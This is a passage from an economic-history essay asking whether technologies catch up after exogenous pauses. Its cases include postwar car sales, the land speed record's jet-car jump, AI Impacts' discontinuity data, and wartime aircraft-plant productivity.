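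These proxies have weaknesses. Arrests depend on how the police behave as well as on how much people drink. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, may fall soon after people drink less, but heavier drinking can take years to cause the disease, so the death rate can miss a recent increase in drinking. The estimates are still good enough to show that alcohol never disappeared. The quantity fell sharply under Prohibition, and much of the recovery came before the ban ended.

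Quantity figures are a much weaker guide to the cost of production. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, accounts for other influences and concludes that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. He suggests that people may not drink much less when prices rise, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal suppliers may have avoided the law cheaply, so prices did not rise much. He points out that one can't separate the effect on supply from the effect on demand without data on both price and quantity.

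The same problem affects the years after repeal. Suppose the cost of making alcohol fell by 20% during the ban, sellers passed on the whole saving, and drinking rises by half a percent for each one percent fall in price. If lower incomes and changed habits had also reduced demand by 40% at any given price, consumption after repeal would be 67% of its old level. A 33% fall in demand with no change in cost would give the same result. Demand was certainly weak in 1933, in the middle of the Great Depression, when American factories sold 65% fewer passenger cars than in 1929. So neither the low consumption after repeal nor its return to the old level over the next decade shows whether production had become cheaper.

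### American cars after 1945

For cars, by contrast, annual records cover both quantity and value. Factories almost stopped making civilian cars in 1942 to produce military equipment, and resumed in 1945. In 1943 they sold about 100 passenger cars nationwide. The table uses Cain's figures, with the average value calculated from total wholesale value in each year's dollars.

| Year | Passenger cars sold | Wholesale value per car | Trucks and buses sold |
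|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 3,717,000 | $638 | 755,000 |
| 1941 | 3,780,000 | $679 | 1,061,000 |
| 1943 | 100 | – | 700,000 |
| 1946 | 2,149,000 | $921 | 941,000 |
| 1947 | 3,558,000 | $1,106 | 1,239,000 |
| 1948 | 3,909,000 | $1,246 | 1,376,000 |
| 1949 | 5,119,000 | $1,299 | 1,134,000 |
| 1950 | 6,666,000 | $1,270 | 1,337,000 |

Car sales did not jump above their earlier level when the halt ended. The War Production Board predicted very high vehicle output for 1946, but car sales that year were 43% below those of 1941 (WardsAuto, 2015). They did not pass the 1941 level until 1948. Sales grew by about 33% a year between 1946 and 1950, which looks very much like catch-up growth.

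Whether sales caught up depends on the trend used for comparison. Sales grew by 3.3% a year between 1920 and 1941, and at that rate they would have reached 5.1 million in 1950. Actual sales were almost a third higher. But from 1932, the worst year of the Depression, to 1941, sales grew by nearly 15% a year. At that rate they would have reached 12.9 million in 1950, almost twice the actual figure. Whether the industry made up for the lost cars also depends on what demand would otherwise have been. If buyers would have bought as many cars each year as they did on average from 1936 to 1941, the industry had made up for all the lost cars by 1955, but if demand would have grown by 3.3% a year, it was still about 17 million cars short that year.

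The stock of registered cars is evidence of deferred demand. FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* (2012) records 29.6 million registered cars at the end of 1941 and an estimated 25.4 million at the end of 1944. The stock fell by 14% while output fell by nearly 100%, because most owners kept their old cars running. Restoring the stock to its 1941 level would have taken 4.2 million cars, more than the factories had sold in 1941, and owners of worn-out cars were also waiting to replace them.

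Prices help to separate this demand from better inputs, which would have let makers sell more cars at lower prices relative to other goods. The wholesale value per car rose by 87% between 1941 and 1950, while consumer prices rose by about 64%. The comparison is imperfect because buyers may have chosen larger or better-equipped cars. Still, higher sales at higher relative prices suggest that demand rose faster than supply.

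Manufacturing in general also shows little sign of having become more efficient. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.4% a year over this period, or about 9% in total. Field's estimate covers all manufacturing, so car makers might have done better, and some of their materials or machines could have improved. But the estimate counts against the idea that the wartime halt left a large store of better inputs for them to use.

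Trucks are another useful comparison because they share many inputs with cars and factories never stopped making them. Military orders make the wartime figures, and probably those for 1941, a poor guide to civilian demand, so 1940 is a better baseline. Relative to that baseline, car sales were well below truck and bus sales in the first years after the war. By 1950, car sales were 79% above their 1940 level, and truck and bus sales were 77% above theirs. If the halt in car production had stored up improvements that car makers could suddenly use, car sales should have grown more than truck sales over the decade, but they grew by about the same percentage, even with a backlog of waiting customers.

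## Records of performance as the measure of progress

Technology-specific metrics, such as top speed for cars, directly measure qualities like speed and safety, which sales figures don't. The record for top speed rises only when someone builds a faster car, not when buyers get richer or steel gets cheaper. But a technology has many qualities, which rarely improve together, so a historian has to choose which to measure.

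### How AI Impacts chose its metrics

Most of the performance data in Heninger's search came from the 21 case studies. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have advanced abruptly. People sent many of these in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora or to claim a bounty, and the researchers found others by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. About fifty suggestions were still waiting for a full investigation when the researchers wrote the methodology.

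Researchers at AI Impacts then looked for metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear, readily available data. One invention can be measured in many ways. A new cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, could change how much cotton a gin can clean per minute in a laboratory, how much a worker cleans in a day, what a dollar's worth of clean cotton costs to produce, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers estimate that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, but they doubt that it brought a large jump in the cost of producing a given value of cotton.

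The kind of metric seems to affect how much sudden progress a researcher finds. Sixteen of the 38 trends track one desirable feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and 13 of these contain a jump of at least ten years. Six trends measure something closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, and only two of these contain a jump. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the researchers were looking for jumps. But it is what one would expect if designers can improve a single feature quickly by neglecting the others.

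Most of the series contain only records, because the researchers enter the best figure they are confident of at each date. Records are also easy to find, since governing bodies and newspapers date them to the day, whereas finding typical performance usually takes a survey.

If the researchers know only that some progress took place between 2010 and 2015, they enter it in 2015. This is cautious, but it matters for overhang because it can turn a gap in the data into a flat stretch followed by a sudden return to the trend, which is the pattern Heninger was looking for.

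The method also subtracts the years elapsed from the years of progress made. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600 when a ban stops it for twenty years. If it reaches 640 on the day the ban ends, it has made twenty years of progress in twenty years, so the size of the jump is zero. A full overhang therefore never counts as a discontinuity, as the researchers acknowledge, unless they have switched to a flatter trend during the pause. This may partly explain why Heninger found that accelerating growth precedes jumps more often than a pause does. He was right to examine the graphs, since a list of discontinuities would have left out the best cases of overhang.

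### What a record leaves out

A record depends on how often people try to break it. Suppose cars of a certain design average 300 mph, with a standard deviation of 10 mph between runs because of differences in wind, surface and driving. The best of ten runs will average about 315 mph, and the best of a hundred about 325 mph. If a war stops the attempts and many drivers try afterwards, the record can jump even though nobody has improved the cars.

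Designers can also raise a record by giving something up. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, reviews several methods that measure many qualities of a technology together. One of them, which Dodson proposed in 1985, treats the state of the art as a surface. In its simplest form, with two qualities x₁ and x₂, designers can build any combination for which

x₁/a₁ + x₂/a₂ = 1,

and progress means larger values of a₁ and a₂. Take a₁ as 400 mph of speed and a₂ as 400 miles of range. A car that does 300 mph for 100 miles lies on the surface, and so does one that does 350 mph for 50 miles. If someone builds the faster car, the speed record rises by 50 mph while the state of the art stays where it was. The method would suit a study of overhang well if it were easier to apply, but Coccia describes the estimation as arbitrary and difficult.

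Finally, a record can't fall. If every team disbanded during a ban and forgot what it knew, the graph would be as flat as if they had all kept practising. Measuring the best ever instead of the best that still exists can greatly change the result. According to AI Impacts, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for those standing at the time.

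### The land speed record

The land speed record is the only case in which Heninger found an exogenous pause followed by faster growth. The record is the average speed of two runs in opposite directions over a measured mile or kilometre. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* took its figures from a public online list without verifying them, but other sources support the important ones. The FIA, the governing body of world motor sport, gives the same speeds for the records of September 1935, November 1965 and October 1997. Dry Lakes Racers Australia's *Land Speed Records 1898-2002* agrees on the mile speeds for 1939 and 1947, but its dates for some records of October 1964 differ by a few days. It also dates the first jet record to September 1963, a month later than the 5 August given by the Los Angeles Times' *Craig Breedlove, former land-speed record holder, dies at 86* (2023)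 and The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). These differences are too small to affect a trend that covers decades.

On 23 August 1939, John Cobb of Britain drove at 367.91 mph on the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, in a car with two piston engines made for aircraft. War broke out in Europe nine days later. Cobb returned to Bonneville in September 1947 and reached 394.19 mph. The gain owed little to wartime progress in engines, because he drove a rebuilt version of the same car with engines of the same type.

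Nobody set another record for almost sixteen years. Then Craig Breedlove, a drag racer from Los Angeles, reached 407.447 mph in a jet car called Spirit of America. Drivers broke the record eight more times in a little over two years, five times in October 1964 and three times in November 1965. Breedlove set the last of these records, 600.601 mph, on 15 November 1965.

Heninger fitted a straight line to the records from 1920 to 1940 and extended it. A line through the 23 records from May 1922 to August 1939 rises by about 14 mph a year and gives the following comparison.

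| Date | Record over the mile (mph) | Extended trend (mph) | Years behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | 368 | 359 | None |
| September 1947 | 394 | 471 | 5½ |
| August 1963 | 407 | 692 | 20 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 724 | 9 |
| October 1970 | 622 | 793 | 12 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,168 | 29 |

The pause in the land speed record from 1939 to 1963 lasted 24 years. When Breedlove set his first record, k, the recovered share of the pause, was only about 0.15. By the end of 1965, drivers had reduced the delay behind the old trend to nine years, so k was about 0.6. The delay then grew again, and the present record, set in 1997, is a speed the old trend would have reached in 1968.

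These results depend on extending the prewar trend as a straight line. The record also grew by about 6% a year between 1922 and 1939, and extending that rate gives about 1,700 mph in 1965, more than twice the speed of sound. Measured against that curve, the drivers recovered only a quarter of the pause. A straight line is more sensible, but even it passes 1,000 mph in the 1980s, so we can't know that cars would have followed it without the war.

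The speed of the recovery depends on the starting date. AI Impacts reports that progress went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, measuring the faster rate from the second jet car, in October 1964. Measured from Breedlove's first record, in August 1963, the rate is about 85 mph a year. That record was only 13 mph faster than Cobb's, and AI Impacts doesn't count it as a discontinuity. When AI Impacts fits a single linear trend to the whole history, it finds no jump of more than ten years. It finds two among the early jet records, of 12 and 13 years, but only when it divides the history into several trends.

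The list of records also omits the start of the recovery. Three jet cars ran at Bonneville in 1962, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Nathan Ostich, a physician, reached 331 mph, and Glenn Leasher got close to 400 mph before a crash killed him. Breedlove's attempt that year also failed, according to Motor Sport's *Obituary*. None of these runs broke the record, so the graph is flat for 1962.

The list also leaves out cost. Breedlove paid $500 for his engine, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while the whole car cost $250,000, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. The engine is the input that is supposed to explain the recovery, but it made up only 0.2% of the cost, so a historian who used average cost as the measure would hardly notice it.

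### Power, thrust and speed

Top speed also understates how much engines improve. At high speed, most of an engine's power goes into pushing air aside. The power needed is approximately

P = ½·ρ·C·A·v³,

where ρ is the density of the air, C the drag coefficient (a number that depends on the car's shape), A its frontal area and v its speed. Speed therefore rises with the cube root of power. Doubling the power adds about 26% to the speed, and doubling the speed takes eight times the power. If engines became 30% more powerful each year during a five-year pause, they would end up 3.71 times as powerful, but the same car would go only 55% faster.

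Used in reverse, the formula shows that Cobb's 7% gain between 1939 and 1947 would have required 23% more power, 19% less drag, or some of each. Going from his second record to Breedlove's last would have taken about 3.5 times the power if drag had followed the same formula, and somewhat more in practice because the drag coefficient rises near the speed of sound.

A jet car's engine, however, pushes directly against the air, so its thrust has to match the drag force, which rises with the square of speed. Doubling the thrust therefore raises the top speed by about 41%. The tyres only have to carry and steer the car, so their grip no longer limits how hard the engine can push it forward. The same improvement in an engine can thus add more or less to the record depending on how the engine drives the car.

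This makes it hard to say whether the jet car was an old technology with a better input or a new design. One reason to call the engine an input is that aircraft makers developed it for their own purposes and the car builders bought it ready-made. But the cars also differed in design, since they needed no transmission, and Breedlove's had three wheels and a narrow body like a fighter plane's. The FIA treated the jet car as a new design. According to Motor Sport, its rules required the engine to drive the wheels, and it declined to recognise the 1963 record because thrust alone propelled the car. The motorcycling federation accepted the record instead.

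In July 1964, Donald Campbell of Britain set an official FIA record of 403.10 mph in Australia, which was slower than Breedlove's. His car, Bluebird, had a 4,000-horsepower gas turbine, a close relative of the jet engine, but the turbine drove the wheels. Because Bluebird put the new kind of engine into the old kind of car, it is the nearest thing to a test of whether the engine was the binding input. It beat Cobb's 1947 record by 9 mph, or about 2%. This suggests that the engine could not have brought the large gains of 1964 and 1965 without the change in design, though one run on one lake bed is little evidence and Campbell was disappointed with the speed.

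It also means that whether a historian finds an overhang depends on which cars the list includes. If it includes only cars driven through their wheels, the record rose from 394 to 403 mph in seventeen years, which is too slow to be catch-up growth. The jump appears only if the list also includes jet cars, as the official one has since December 1964, when the two federations agreed to recognise the faster of their records.

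Coccia describes this relation between a technology and its parts as one between a host and its parasites, and proposes a coefficient that shows whether a part lags behind the host, keeps pace with it or develops faster. If a car and its engine improve steadily together, the coefficient can't show which drove the other, or how much of the car's progress came from the engine. Steady growth makes it impossible to separate experience from time in the cost data for the same reason. Coccia also quotes a 1995 work by Kauffman and Macready, who point out that a more powerful engine changes which tyres, suspension and even roads are best. A large improvement in an input may therefore always bring some redesign with it, and the Bonneville cars are an extreme case.

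### Does the case count?

Heninger's explanation is consistent with an overhang. In AI Impacts' search, he argues that the war moved industry to more important work while engines kept improving, and that private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. He discounts the case because the record didn't quite regain its trend, another pause followed, and so little depended on the record. Even the most expensive record cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He suggests that if the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier and growth would have been smoother.

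A reader of his post asked why its summary was a flat "No" when it contained this example, and would have preferred a count of the closest cases, with none matching and one barely matching. The reader has a point, because an incomplete recovery is still a partial overhang, and whether growth lasts has little to do with how dangerous the jump is. A government that had seen a capability rise by 47% in 27 months, as this record did between August 1963 and November 1965, would not be much reassured if it then stopped rising. The argument about money is also weaker than it looks. More money would have brought the jet car forward because nothing prevented people from building one, but it would not speed up progress under a ban that developers obeyed.

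A better reason for doubt is that the war explains only part of the pause. It ended in 1945, eighteen years before the first jet record, and Cobb was back at Bonneville in 1947. After that, the obstacles could have been the shortage of jet engines, the FIA's rule, a lack of interest or the limits of wheel-driven cars. The shortage and the rule are exogenous, unlike the limits of wheel-driven cars. The supply of engines also looks different from Heninger's description. All three jet cars of 1962 used the engine of the F-86 Sabre, a military fighter, so the date that mattered was probably when used military engines came onto the market, not when airliners began to fly with jets.

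The same record contains an earlier pause that was not followed by catch-up growth. A steam car reached about 128 mph in January 1906, and no official record was faster until May 1922. In the meantime, the First World War had produced large aircraft engines, which several record cars of the 1920s used. Yet growth was similar before and after the pause, as Heninger notes. The record rose by about 12 mph a year between 1898 and 1906, and by about 14 mph a year after the pause. The case is imperfect, because the pause began eight years before the war and would be shorter if it took into account an American run of almost 150 mph in 1919, which the international body didn't recognise. But the later case is imperfect in the same way, so if the jet cars count as evidence for overhang, these cars should count as evidence against it.

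### Pauses that nobody imposed

The graph for optical fibre looks most like an overhang. It plots the amount of data a fibre carries each second multiplied by the distance the signal travels before equipment has to renew it. A fibre that carries 10 gigabits a second over 10 kilometres scores the same as one that carries 1 gigabit a second over 100 kilometres, so the graph can't show whether engineers improved the data rate or the distance.

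Heninger explains that the apparent single trend is a series of S-curves, one for each generation of cable. Progress within a generation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The fourth generation needed three design changes at once, which alone can produce the shape of an overhang. If engineers work on all three changes in parallel, and each change is equally likely to succeed at any moment and takes four years on average, the slowest of the three will take about 7.3 years on average. If each change also doubles performance, a generation that needs one change arrives after four years and is twice as good, while a generation that needs all three arrives after about seven and is eight times as good. This produces a longer flat stretch and a steeper recovery, without a ban or any improvement in an outside input. In the data, the old trend continued for at least another decade, through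 the fifth and sixth generations. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in this series, as expected, since its method does not count progress that arrives late.

The record energy of particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to collide particles at high energy, followed one S-curve from about 1930 to 1945, another from 1945 to 1970 and a third from 1970 to 2010. According to Heninger, growth slowed each time because existing designs brought diminishing gains, and it sped up again when physicists introduced new ones. A commenter on his post gave the cyclotron, an early circular accelerator, as an example. A new method like this might raise energies by a few orders of magnitude, but only after several rounds of improvement, of which the first and last bring the least. Because one curve gives way to the next around 1945, a historian with only the graph could easily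 mistake the change for a wartime pause and recovery.

The choice of metric matters a great deal here too. Heninger's graph shows the energy available in the collision, which is what matters to physicists. If a beam of protons with energy E strikes protons at rest, this energy is roughly √(2·E·mc²), where mc² is the energy equivalent to a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electronvolts. A beam of 100 billion electronvolts therefore provides only about 14 billion. If two such beams meet head-on, all 200 billion are available. Switching from a fixed target to colliding beams can thus raise the available energy about fourteenfold without changing the energy of each beam, which is another common measure of an accelerator.

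The shape of a curve therefore can't establish its cause. The curve for optical fibre is almost exactly what overhang would produce, but it had a different cause. Overhang does explain at least part of the land speed record, even though that curve fits less well. To establish the cause, a historian needs other evidence about who wanted to build something better and what stopped them.

### Improvement without production

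Records can also capture progress that happens with hardly any production experience. Funk and Magee described such progress in 2015, according to Lafond and colleagues. In a 2016 study, Magee and others compared Moore's law with Wright's across 28 technical domains, using record performances from many designs and factories. They concluded, as quoted by Coccia, that Moore's law "appears to be more fundamental" than Wright's. They acknowledged that experience may be a better guide to a single design in a single factory, which fits the wartime aircraft plants.

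This result may come partly from using records. When one design stops improving, another can overtake it and set the new record, so a series drawn from many designs can keep rising smoothly through stoppages that would be obvious in any one factory. Coccia mentions earlier work by Koh and Magee that used even broader metrics. They grouped technologies by whether they store, transport or transform information and energy, and found continuous progress in each group regardless of which devices were ahead. A ban on one device might cause no visible pause in such a measure, because another device would take its place.

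Suppose a government bans production of a technology for five years but allows research. Researchers can keep setting records in the laboratory. If they improve the best prototype by 20% a year, it will be about 2.5 times as good by the end of the ban. Customers could see a sudden leap when sales resume, even though the record improved steadily throughout. The first products would probably fall short of the best prototype, since a device that works once in a laboratory may be hard to make in quantity.

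This is the most favourable case for an overhang, because both design and inputs keep improving while the product is off the market. But it assumes research continues at its old pace. Researchers who improve a technology before its first sale usually have backers who expect to sell it one day, and a ban would give those backers a reason to stop paying unless they trusted the government to lift the ban on time.

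## Whether general industrial capacity counts as an input

The jet car's input, the jet engine, was easy to name. Many technologies have no single component like it, but better factories, tools and skills improve nearly all of them. Heninger allowed for this by accepting a whole society's industrial capacity as an input. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of American aircraft plants in the Second World War, describes how such general capacity can help. Before the war, manufacturers built aircraft almost by hand, though each needed hundreds of thousands of parts. A Ford executive who visited a San Diego factory compared the work to the way "a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". During the war, aircraft makers adopted interchangeable parts and assembly lines, partly with advice and managers from the car industry, which had used these methods for decades. Tracking only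 engines or aluminium would miss this improvement in production methods.

However, the car industry's methods were already available in the 1930s, when military aircraft orders were too small and irregular to make those methods worthwhile. The shortage of orders limited the aircraft industry, so more industrial skill elsewhere in the country did little for it until orders came.

Some widely used inputs also have histories of their own. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) gives the example of the transistor, which replaced bulky, fragile vacuum tubes in computers, telephone lines and audio amplifiers. A historian of any of these technologies could measure transistors directly. A general measure of capacity is most useful for gains that come from many small sources at once.

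### Measuring capacity

The best-known official measure of industrial capacity is the US Federal Reserve's, which covers manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines capacity as sustainable maximum output, the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule. This definition allows for normal downtime and assumes that the plant can get enough labour and materials to run its existing equipment. According to the *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes*, the utilisation rate is an index of output divided by an index of capacity.

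The index assumes that labour and materials are available, so the capacity it measures may be far more than existing plants could use on the day a ban ends. A country's shipyards could have plenty of capacity by this measure even if a steel shortage kept them from building anything.

The result also depends on what counts as a realistic schedule. Ilzetzki compares the hours worked in an aircraft plant with the hours it would work if it ran day and night, all week, with as many workers as on its first shift. By this measure, the median plant reached 52% (roughly 87 hours a week) at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% (roughly 60 hours) in a typical year before or after the war. If 60 hours is the realistic schedule, the plant was running almost 50% above its sustainable capacity in 1942, even though it stood idle for nearly half the week.

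Historians of earlier periods, or of countries without such surveys, often have to use national totals for steel production or energy consumption. Both are crude measures because they record what an economy made or used rather than what it could have made. Steel output falls in a depression even though the furnaces are still standing. Energy use can mislead even in good years. American coal plants became about ten times as efficient between the 1880s and the 1960s, so measuring the electricity industry's growth by the coal it burned would miss most of that growth.

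### Capacity inferred from output

These proxies are also misleading if a historian uses output to measure both a technology's progress and its input, because the two measures will then rise together whether or not the actual progress and input did.

*About the G.17* explains that the Federal Reserve's index expresses capacity as a percentage of actual output in 2017. This only sets the unit and doesn't make the index circular. The calculation is a bigger problem, because it starts by dividing an index of production by a utilisation rate. If output stands at 80 and plants report that they are running at 80%, capacity is 100. The capacity estimate is therefore only as independent of output as the plants' reports are.

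A ban could make those reports misleading. Suppose it cuts an industry's output from 80 to 40. Managers who still have all their equipment should report 40% utilisation, which leaves measured capacity at 100. But after a few years they may count only the production lines they still staff, and report 80%. Measured capacity would then be 50, although nobody had scrapped a machine. When the ban ended and output returned to 80, measured capacity would return to 100, and a surge in the input would seem to have caused the recovery.

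Physical measures avoid some of these problems. Ilzetzki measures the capital of aircraft plants by floor space in square feet, which doesn't depend on prices or on a manager's idea of normal operation. But the figures include only space in active use, so they too would fall to zero if a ban closed the plant. The best evidence of the capacity available to a paused technology therefore comes from data on other industries, such as counts of their machine tools or of trained workers whom the technology's makers could recruit.

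### An input that nearly always grows

Industrial capacity grows over most periods in most industrial countries. If a historian accepts it as the input, almost every exogenous pause in the last two centuries meets the condition that the input kept improving, so the condition is nearly useless for choosing cases.

General capacity grows slowly, so even a real effect would usually be too small to notice. Heninger's finding of many pauses and hardly any recoveries is therefore only weak evidence against overhangs. In the square-root form of the production function, design and the input contribute equally. If the input grows by 3% a year, instead of the 30% in the earlier example, it is 16% larger after a five-year pause, and the technology can improve by less than 8% on the first day. That improvement equals about eight months of the old trend if design would otherwise have improved by 20% a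 year, and it is smaller than an ordinary year's fluctuation in the cost of many products.

A long pause is a better test because capacity has more time to grow. At the same rate, capacity doubles in about 24 years, which is how long the land speed record stood almost still, from 1939 to 1963. But almost everything else changes over 24 years too, including who wants the technology and what has replaced it. The effect of general capacity is therefore easiest to isolate in short pauses, but it is also smallest there.

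### More capacity, but for something else

War is the most common exogenous pause in Heninger's material, and it can expand industrial capacity while diverting it from civilian use. American factories expanded greatly in the Second World War to make weapons. According to Ilzetzki, government consumption and investment rose from 9% of national output at the start of the war to 44% in 1945. That cut the share left for everyone else from 91% to 56%, so total output had to grow by more than 60% for civilians to have as much as before. Aircraft procurement alone peaked at a tenth of the country's pre-war output, while civilian car production practically stopped.

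This does not by itself rule out an overhang. Makers of a paused technology have no use for the input during the pause, so others' use of it matters only if it delays the makers' access afterwards. By 1948 the government's share had fallen back to 16%, which released a great deal of labour and factory space, but car sales didn't pass their 1941 level until that year.

Some kinds of capacity are easier to convert to other uses than others. Buildings made up about 60% of capital investment in aircraft assembly plants, and many of them could have housed other work, but the specialised tools for shaping a bomber's wing could not make a car door. Conversion also takes time. In Ilzetzki's data, spending on new buildings was most closely related to the floor space in use nine months later. If converting a plant to another product took about as long, a historian should not expect the full benefit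 as soon as a pause ends.

### The slowest supplier

A measure of total capacity can also rise while the supplier a technology needs most falls behind. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson give the example of the car, where better engine software and safety sensors bring no breakthrough unless batteries, drivetrains and tyres also improve. The first commercially successful hybrid car, the Toyota Prius of 1997, still relied mainly on petrol because its battery could provide only supplementary power. Lithium-ion batteries date from 1973, and engineers refined them in the 1980s, but only later did they make it possible to mass-produce fully electric cars. An average of all the car's inputs would have shown fast progress long before then.

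To find out whether this happens generally, Acemoglu and colleagues studied 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007, in five-year periods. They also ran the analysis with 42 industries outside manufacturing, for which the data begin in 1987. For each industry, they calculated the average growth in its suppliers' total factor productivity, weighting each supplier by its share of the industry's spending on inputs. They also calculated the variance, which shows how unevenly the suppliers progressed. They then estimated

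industry's productivity growth = a × (average supplier growth) + b × (variance of supplier growth) + other terms.

If uneven progress holds an industry back, b should be negative. In their baseline estimate for manufacturing, a is 0.81 and b is −0.744, with a standard error of 0.121. When they let each industry have its own long-term trend, b is −0.912.

Suppose an industry spends equally on two suppliers. If both become 10% more productive in five years, the variance in their improvement is zero. If one improves by 20% and the other not at all, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.01, and the industry's growth is about 0.7 percentage points lower. This reduction is small next to the 8 points associated with the suppliers' average progress. In the min form of the production function, by contrast, a supplier that didn't improve would stop the industry's growth completely.

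The equation also implies that faster progress by a leading supplier usually helps. With the baseline coefficients, it does harm only if that supplier is already more than 54 percentage points ahead of the average over five years. The estimates therefore support a weaker version of the objection, that a general index overstates the useful input when progress is uneven but still has some value.

The effect on the whole economy could still be large, because suppliers' progress has become more uneven. The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, and computers and electronics accounted for much of the rise. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, average productivity growth in manufacturing would have been 6.5% in 1997–2007 instead of 3.3%. They call such estimates suggestive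 and far from definitive.

The 2023 draft of *Bottlenecks*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, shows why that caution is needed. The same calculation there gave 3.1%, compared with an actual rate of −1.6%. The draft weighted industries by their real value added, while the published version weighted them by their nominal sales. The estimated gain from more even progress is a few percentage points in both versions, but the choice of weights determined whether measured productivity in American manufacturing rose or fell.

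Another difficulty is that a new technology can raise productivity in an industry and some of its suppliers at the same time, which could link them without any bottleneck. To address this in the draft, the researchers used productivity growth in the same supplier industries in France, Germany and Britain to predict growth in the United States. The estimate of b hardly changed, from −0.876 to −0.902, although its margin of error more than doubled. The estimate also stayed negative when they left out computers and electronics.

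Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, raise a more serious doubt, which is that the productivity figures at the core of the study look very different from those in other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with data they consider better, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. Their data divide the economy into fewer and broader industries, so they may hide the slow suppliers that hold back growth. But the original result could equally come from errors in the detailed data. The dispute gives historians of overhang a reason to examine each of a technology's suppliers instead of applying a general correction for unevenness.

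### How hard a limit is capacity?

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft for the war. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to reach it. Ilzetzki reports that American factories made about twice the goal in 1944 alone. Part of the increase came from new plants and workers, since floor space and hours worked in aircraft assembly both grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level. But monthly output grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level, and the total weight of aircraft produced grew even more because the aircraft became larger.

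Ilzetzki wanted to know whether the pressure of orders itself had made plants more productive. The monthly reports that manufacturers sent to the Army Air Forces cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-model combinations. They include the hours of labour spent on the last aircraft delivered each month, which allow a comparison in physical units, unaffected by price changes.

The government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so a simple comparison of orders and productivity would mislead. Ilzetzki therefore divided the aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted the demand on each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same type that month. Military needs decided the choice between types, as they did for war production as a whole. For example, the armed forces needed trainers most in the early years,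 and many more transport aircraft once the ground campaigns began.

In the working paper, each 1% increase in demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, after allowing for labour, floor space and how intensively the plant used its capital. Ilzetzki's July 2021 slides gave 0.2%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the peer-reviewed version, again reports that demand raised productivity, with the gains concentrated in plants with tighter capacity constraints.

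This concentration is the most important result for a study of capacity. The working paper compares plants that used their capital intensively at the start of the war with plants that used it less. After the same increase in demand, the busier plants gained about 60% more in output per hour and about twice as much in total factor productivity. They also outsourced about 10% of their production hours within six months of a jump in orders, while the less busy plants did not increase outsourcing. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that is already full has more to gain from finding a better method than a plant that can meet new orders by running longer.

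The busier plants were also older, which might explain the difference. The gap between the two groups remained when Ilzetzki added plant age to the analysis, but this check offers little protection because the instrument predicts demand poorly in it. The statistic for how well it does so is only 3 in Ilzetzki's online appendix (2024), and economists usually want at least 10. Ilzetzki also could not cleanly separate the effect of current orders from that of accumulated experience, because the two moved closely together.

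If the main result is right, measured capacity limits output only temporarily. Suppose orders for a product double after a pause, and the estimate of a third of a percent holds for so large a change. Productivity would then rise by about 26% within a year, and factories would need only 59% more labour and capital to double their output. A forecaster who treated capacity before the rush as a fixed ceiling would underestimate growth.

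The same result makes an overhang harder to recognise, because gains that plants make under pressure, like those of the wartime shipyards, have not built up during the pause. Timing can help distinguish the two, since makers can use stored-up capacity as soon as they get it, whereas the gains in the aircraft plants took months to develop. Annual figures would usually be too coarse to show this difference.

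### When the technology is a whole economy

One could treat the whole economy as the technology, instead of counting industrial capacity as an input to one technology. Many economies grew unusually fast after the Second World War, and one explanation closely resembles an overhang. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in the 1960s that the fast growth would last until each economy returned to the trend it would have followed without the war. He thought the skill of the workforce set this trend. War had wrecked factories and disrupted trade, but people's knowledge and training had kept developing, and for years the economy produced less than its workers were capable of.

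This is a stronger claim than that countries repaired their war damage. Suppose an economy's trend growth is 2% a year and a six-year war leaves output at half its pre-war level, or 44% of the trend. Suppose also that the economy then closes a tenth of the remaining gap (in logarithms) each year, on top of its trend growth. It grows by almost 11% in the first year and regains its pre-war level after a little over nine years. If only repairs had raised growth above the trend rate, growth should now slow to 2%. On Jánossy's account, it is still about 5%, because the trend kept rising during the war and the recovery, and output is still below it.

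An econometric test of the thesis can take the form

growth = g + λ × (gap below the old trend),

where g is the trend rate of growth and λ is the share of the gap that the economy closes each year. The thesis predicts that λ is above zero and that g is the same after the war as before. If λ is zero, the wartime loss is permanent. If g is higher after the war, something besides recovery has speeded up growth.

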